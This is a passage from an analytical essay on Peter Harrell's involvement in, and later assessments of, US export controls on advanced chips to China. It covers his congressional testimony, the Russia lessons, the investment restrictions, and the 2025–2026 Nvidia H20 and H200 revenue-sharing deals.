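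Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment asked Estevez whether he had weighed the damage to China's economy, which might exceed the damage to its military. Estevez replied that it could be a consideration but that national security would override it. He added that the rules affected only the high end of the chip business. His answer doesn't show whether the military benefit was worth the economic harm.

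### The evidence on Harrell

It is fairly clear that Sullivan set the aim and BIS turned it into regulations. Wolf praised the bureau's leaders and staff for carrying out the national security adviser's instructions. Estevez called the rules part of a review of China policy that he had announced to Congress in July, and said he had "top-down coverage" to act on national security whatever the effect on trade. The committee that approved the changes for the 28 listed organisations consists of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury, and the NSC has no vote on it.

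It is harder to say who did the work at the White House. When Estevez listed the people negotiating with allies, he named Sullivan, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, the national security staff as a group, and Thea Kendler, his assistant secretary for export administration. Chhabra led the NSC's technology and national security office, whose subject fits the rules best. Brookings' *Global China* (2022), the transcript of a public event held a week before the rules came out, records him discussing technology competition with China. He is a more obvious candidate than Harrell to have run the NSC's part of the work, but his job title and a speaking engagement do not prove that he did.

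In the widely read *How Oct 7 Went Down, AI Avatars, Farewell My Concubine*, Slesinger imagined a small, fast-moving White House team with strong political backing. He had worked in the US government but said he had no inside knowledge of this team, and he named nobody. His account therefore does not help establish how the controls were made or what part Harrell played.

The most direct evidence of Harrell's involvement is ChinaTalk's mention of export controls, which could refer entirely to Russia. The supply chain reviews he co-led had also recommended controls on chipmaking tools. His post dealt with the trade and diplomatic effects of such measures, so he may well have attended meetings on the rules or commented on drafts. All this suggests he was involved to some degree, but none of it shows what he did.

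His biographies, however, don't mention the October rules, which is weak evidence that he did not lead the work on them. The rules became one of the administration's best-known economic security measures, so a former official who had led that work would have good reason to mention it. A smaller role could easily go unlisted. Neither the biographies nor ChinaTalk's description records whether Harrell pressed for the country-wide approach, which he has since defended, or tried to narrow it.

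## How has Harrell explained and judged these choices since?

Harrell left the White House at the end of 2022 and has since commented on its policies as a think-tank scholar and lawyer. He gives his fullest judgement of the chip controls in *Testimony of Peter E. Harrell* (2024), a statement dated May 16 for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission. He took questions on it a week later alongside Kevin Wolf, the former BIS official, and Giovanna Cinelli of George Mason University's National Security Institute. The transcript is in the commission's *Hearing on Key Economic Strategies for Leveling the U.S.-China Playing Field* (2024).

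Nineteen months after the October 2022 controls were issued, Harrell wrote that they had "the hallmarks of a successful export control strategy". In person, he said they would probably slow China's chip and AI development if the government enforced them well. Both times he assessed the administration's decisions without describing any role of his own in making them.

### Why a whole country and not named companies

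Harrell's case for country-wide controls is mainly about enforcement. He cited military-civil fusion and pointed out that outsiders can see little of China's market and that companies there can pass controlled goods to one another after import. A country-wide control avoids much of these problems because the exporter only needs to know what the product is and that it is going to China. He called the change "an important strategic pivot" and expected the United States to need the same approach for other Chinese technology sectors.

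His main example was Huawei. He told the commission that restrictions on exports and investment had slowed the company for a couple of years, but that it was expanding again in telecommunications and had moved into new businesses such as cars. The example only partly supports his argument, because a country-wide rule would have helped if Huawei recovered by buying through front companies, but would have helped less if it recovered because Chinese suppliers learned to make what it needed.

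Harrell wanted to keep firm-based measures. For Huawei, he favoured moving towards the Treasury's blocking sanctions, which cut a company off from the American financial system. He also favoured licences for foreign telephone companies that still had Huawei equipment in their networks. He thought the entity list would remain useful against Chinese companies operating in third countries, for example in Southeast Asia.

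### Chokepoints and the size of the yard

Harrell also thought the controls were well targeted because they covered products that China could not readily make for itself, which he called chokepoints. Controls on other products mostly shift sales to other suppliers.

He wanted officials to look for more of them. He suggested starting with the White House science office's list of 18 critical and emerging technologies, which includes AI, robotics and advanced materials. He thought that list was too narrow, and added older defence industries such as aerospace, where China still relied on Western parts and expertise. At the hearing he also mentioned shipbuilding. He said that when he was last in government, officials had not looked hard at some of these sectors for at least several years.

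Harrell based his reasoning on Sullivan's call for the largest possible lead. He said this call changed how officials weighed lost sales against slowing China down, and he wanted them to make the same trade-off for China's defence industries. Aaron Friedberg, one of the commissioners, said this closely resembled the thinking behind Cold War controls on the Soviet Union.

A list of eighteen fields plus aerospace and shipbuilding is hard to reconcile with "small yard, high fence", Sullivan's phrase for strict controls on a limited set of technologies, which Harrell said he generally supported. He could reply that officials would control only the chokepoints within each field, but he gave no rule for deciding how many chokepoints would be too many. He said only that the government still needed agreement, at home and with allies, on which technologies to control.

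### Revising the rules and going first

Nvidia worked around the first version of the controls with its A800 chip, and tighter rules followed in October 2023. Harrell saw the repeated revision as "a strength, not a weakness", though it could also suggest that the first version was badly drawn. He reasoned that starting with narrower controls lets officials find and fix gaps, and lowers the risk of unintended damage, which could be severe in an economy as large as China's.

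Cinelli was more critical. She pointed out that BIS had to issue a third rule in April 2024 to correct the first two, and that it reimposed restrictions on some items it had earlier left out. Each change costs companies and universities money. She objects to careless drafting, while Harrell defends learning from experience, so both may be right.

Revision is also hard to reconcile with another of his recommendations, to leave as little time as possible between signalling a control and enforcing it. Huawei stockpiled Western chips before the 2020 controls on it took effect. Chinese chipmakers did the same with machines in 2023, in the months before Japanese and Dutch controls began. Harrell cited a Bloomberg report that China had bought a near-record $40 billion of chipmaking equipment. If buyers expect BIS to tighten the rules every year or so, they always have a reason to stockpile. Harrell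 thought the benefit of stockpiling fades as companies use up their reserves. That is truer of chips than of machines, which can keep running for many years if someone services them.

Like Estevez, Harrell thought allies might wait for the United States to move first, which he attributed to domestic politics. He considered going first reasonable as long as American officials were negotiating with allies and had a plausible way to bring them along. Japan and the Netherlands later imposed restrictions, which supports his view. But servicing was a weak point here too, because he acknowledged that allies, unlike the United States, had not stopped their own citizens from servicing chipmaking machines already in China.

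Wolf told the same hearing that a rule is "by definition ineffective" if it bars Americans from work that a foreign competitor then takes over. In his experience, most American controls cause great disruption for a year or so and then weaken as foreign suppliers see the opportunity. How fast this happens depends on the technology: "Sometimes it's 20 years, sometimes it's two days." If he is right, acting first gives the United States a limited period in which to persuade allies. Harrell backed Wolf's proposal for a senior envoy to work full time on persuading them.

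### The cost to American companies

Harrell conceded that controls are expensive for American business. Companies spend money on compliance instead of research, and they will not build factories to serve markets they have lost. If Washington acts alone too often, foreign manufacturers may redesign their products to avoid American parts, which would also weaken later controls.

But he warned against exaggerating these costs. China accounts for about 29% of the world's chip sales, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association. Many of those chips go into electronics assembled there for export, so Harrell expected the share to fall as manufacturers moved assembly elsewhere. The 29% also includes every kind of chip, while the October 2022 controls applied to the most advanced, so the share of sales directly at risk is much smaller.

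Harrell compared the costs of the controls with the cost of a war over Taiwan, which outside studies put in the trillions of dollars. The comparison helps his case only if the controls make such a war less likely, and he gave no estimate of that. He did ask for better figures on the costs of the controls, and he wanted BIS to have its own economists, as the Treasury's sanctions office had had since 2023.

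### What he learned from Russia

Harrell used the export controls on Russia to judge how much the United States could expect such controls to achieve. He relied on a January 2024 study by the Kyiv School of Economics, which found that Russia's imports of military-related goods fell sharply in 2022 and then recovered as Russia found new suppliers.

| Russian imports, late 2023 | Compared with before the invasion |
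|---|---|
| "Battlefield goods" | about 10% lower |
| "Critical components" | about 29% lower |

Harrell thought this showed that the controls had helped wear down Russia's arms industry. He added that Russia would hardly have turned to Iran and North Korea for weapons if its own factories were working well. A less generous reading is that Russia made up most of its losses within two years, despite a large coalition against it.

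The same study traced 2,800 foreign components from Russian weapons recovered in Ukraine. Western companies accounted for 95% of them and Chinese companies for about 4%. Harrell suspected that many of the Western parts came from factories in China or other third countries and reached Russia through smugglers, mostly without the companies' knowledge. He concluded that better compliance by Western companies could matter at least as much as pressure on Chinese suppliers.

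He proposed a campaign like the one the Treasury ran after the September 11 attacks. The Treasury had brought fewer but much larger sanctions cases, so a bank that might once have expected a fine of about $1 million could face one of $500 million. Banks rebuilt their compliance systems in response. For valuable goods such as chipmaking tools, he suggested tracking tags that could disable a machine if it turned up in the wrong place. He also wanted the government to consider sanctions on companies in non-participating countries that sold China advanced chips or tools, and on the institutions that helped them. Biden had authorised similar sanctions in December 2023 against foreign banks that financed sales of dual-use goods to Russia.

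Harrell was more pessimistic about deterrence. The threat of sanctions and export controls had not stopped Vladimir Putin from invading Ukraine, and Harrell feared that Xi Jinping would likewise treat them as "a price to be paid" for Taiwan. He said the United States should still impose them if China attacked, but that fear of losing, rather than economic penalties, might prevent an attack. He therefore wanted controls that slowed China's military years in advance.

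### The same reasoning applied to investment

Four months earlier, on January 17, 2024, Harrell had made a similar case about American money at a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing, published as *Examining the Flow of U.S. Money into China's Military Might* (2024). He said he had worked in the administration on what became Biden's August 2023 order restricting American investment in Chinese semiconductors, quantum computing and AI. One of the hardest problems had been defining AI so that the rules covered advanced models and surveillance tools but not a hotel's customer-service chatbot.

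He explained the gap with a hypothetical case. Export controls stop an American company from shipping an advanced chipmaking tool to China, but they do not stop an American investor from putting $20 million into a Chinese start-up trying to build the same tool, then helping it hire engineers and find customers.

Harrell cited Huawei as a reason for the restriction to cover whole sectors. When the Trump administration limited exports to the company, he said, China set up front companies to obtain the technology. A list of forbidden companies also comes too late for start-ups. SenseTime, which makes surveillance technology, had American investors as early as 2017, but the US government did not understand its role in Xinjiang until 2019.

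Representative Andy Barr, a Kentucky Republican, disputed the idea that a sector rule is always stronger. He argued that such a rule leaves a Chinese company free to collect state subsidies, sell its products around the world and raise money from other foreigners, while blocking sanctions can deter foreigners as well as Americans from dealing with it. Harrell agreed that sanctions had a place but warned about using them on very large companies. He said that all of China's big mobile operators were on a Pentagon list of companies linked to the military, and that blocking them would leave American companies' employees in China unable to use the telephone.

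Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, doubted that the restriction would leave anyone short of money, since China could easily find $20 million for a good investment. Harrell answered that American investors also bring expertise and contacts. That is plausible, though the benefit of withholding them is hard to measure. Harrell told the committee that he knew of no public total for the investments that had harmed national security.

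A sector rule can catch a start-up that no official has heard of, while sanctions do more damage to a large, well-known company. Harrell wanted both, and as with chips, he advised Congress to start with a narrow list of sectors and add to it later.

### Did the controls speed up China's self-reliance?

The research firm Rhodium Group and, in September 2026, the innovation policy scholar Charles Wessner have raised a more basic objection, that the controls accelerated China's drive to make its own chips. Harrell had accepted much of the premise in January 2024, when he told the House committee that SMIC and other Chinese companies had responded to American pressure by trying to "double down" on domestic development. But unlike these critics, he saw this as a reason to tighten the controls and to cut off American investment too.

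The disagreement is partly about what China would have done without the controls. If Beijing was already spending as much as it usefully could on chipmaking, selling China more chips would have helped its AI companies without slowing its chipmakers. If Chinese companies would have kept buying from Nvidia, the controls gave Huawei customers it could not otherwise have won. Harrell described Beijing's pursuit of industrial strength as a "years-long quest", which puts him nearer the first view. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the controls, so the evidence is mainly about how far China has progressed.

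China is still well behind in computing capacity. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work. One would expect a shortage of good chips if the controls on chipmaking tools were working.

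The Chinese AI company DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for one of its models, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Chinese chips are therefore good enough for some commercial work. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that the restricted Nvidia chips that had ended up in China draw more than 1.5 gigawatts of power. Huawei's output alone therefore understates the computing power available in China.

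On balance, the controls do not appear to have brought China level with the United States in AI hardware, contrary to the strongest form of the objection. They may still have made Chinese chipmakers more capable by 2026 than those firms would otherwise have been, and the gap in data centres does not rule that out.

Harrell ended his 2024 statement by saying that export controls matter less to the American lead than investment and innovation at home and in allied countries, because no control can keep China from a technology "that China simply invents first."

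### The H20 payment and chip policy since 2025

The second Trump administration soon had to decide which chips companies could sell to China. Nvidia had designed the H20 for Chinese customers to stay within the limits BIS set in October 2023. It is worse than Nvidia's best chips at training AI models but very good at running them. In April 2025 the administration began requiring a licence to sell it to China. By August the administration had agreed to let Nvidia and AMD sell such chips there in return for 15% of the revenue.

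Harrell discussed the deal that month with Rozenshtein, Egan and colleagues on *Scaling Laws* (2025), a podcast about AI and law. He left the technical assessment of the chips to the other guests and focused on the payment. If selling the H20 endangered national security, he said, giving the government 15% of the proceeds did not reduce the danger. Officials could have demanded a weaker chip or restricted who used it. He thought Trump had accepted the case for selling the H20 and then seen a chance to raise money.

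He also thought the payment was probably illegal, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 bars the Commerce Department from charging a fee for processing or issuing an export licence. This view assumed that the payment was tied to the licence, since the terms of the deal were not public.

Harrell found the constitutional case less clear. The Constitution forbids taxes on articles exported from any state, but the government could argue that Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan and that only a design, which is not an "article", leaves the United States. Harrell thought a challenger should probably still win, but finding one was difficult because Nvidia would rather keep 85% of its Chinese revenue than have none. In Export Compliance Daily's *US cut of chip export revenue to China raises legal questions* (2025), he predicted that other exporters would sue if such fees became routine. He also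 warned of "perverse budgetary incentives" for agencies to approve dangerous sales.

In December 2025 Trump extended the idea to a stronger chip, announcing that Nvidia could sell its H200 to China for a 25% charge. On January 13, 2026, BIS issued a rule easing licensing for the H200 and a comparable AMD chip, according to Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026).

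This time the government collected its share as an import tariff. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* explains that the chips travel from Taiwan to the United States for a security review, and that the importer pays the tariff before they go on to China. The detour may be an attempt to avoid the ban on licence fees. An article in Lawfare, a legal publication, still called the charge illegal under the same 2018 law. Harrell's August argument concerned a fee tied to a licence, so it does not automatically apply to a tariff.

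A Commerce Department official told Congress on February 24 that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026).

By late 2026, attention had turned to smuggling, and policy was tightening again. In November, Yang reported that even institutions on the American blacklist had obtained Nvidia products (*Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*, 2026). On November 29, NEC director Kevin Hassett said the government would tighten controls if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China (Bloomberg, *US to Tighten Controls If Chips Reached China, Hassett Says*, 2026). Nanos and colleagues wrote that by December 4 BIS had issued a new interim rule and more bills were on the way in Congress.

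The Commerce Department also turned to the entity list, an older tool that targets individual firms. On November 23 it moved to add Megaspeed, a Singapore company, and six affiliates over suspected diversion of Nvidia chips to China, as Stanciuc reported in *US blacklists Megaspeed* (2026). Harrell had said in 2024 that the list would still be needed in Southeast Asia, where a rule covering exports to China does not by itself stop a sale to a local company that passes the chips on.
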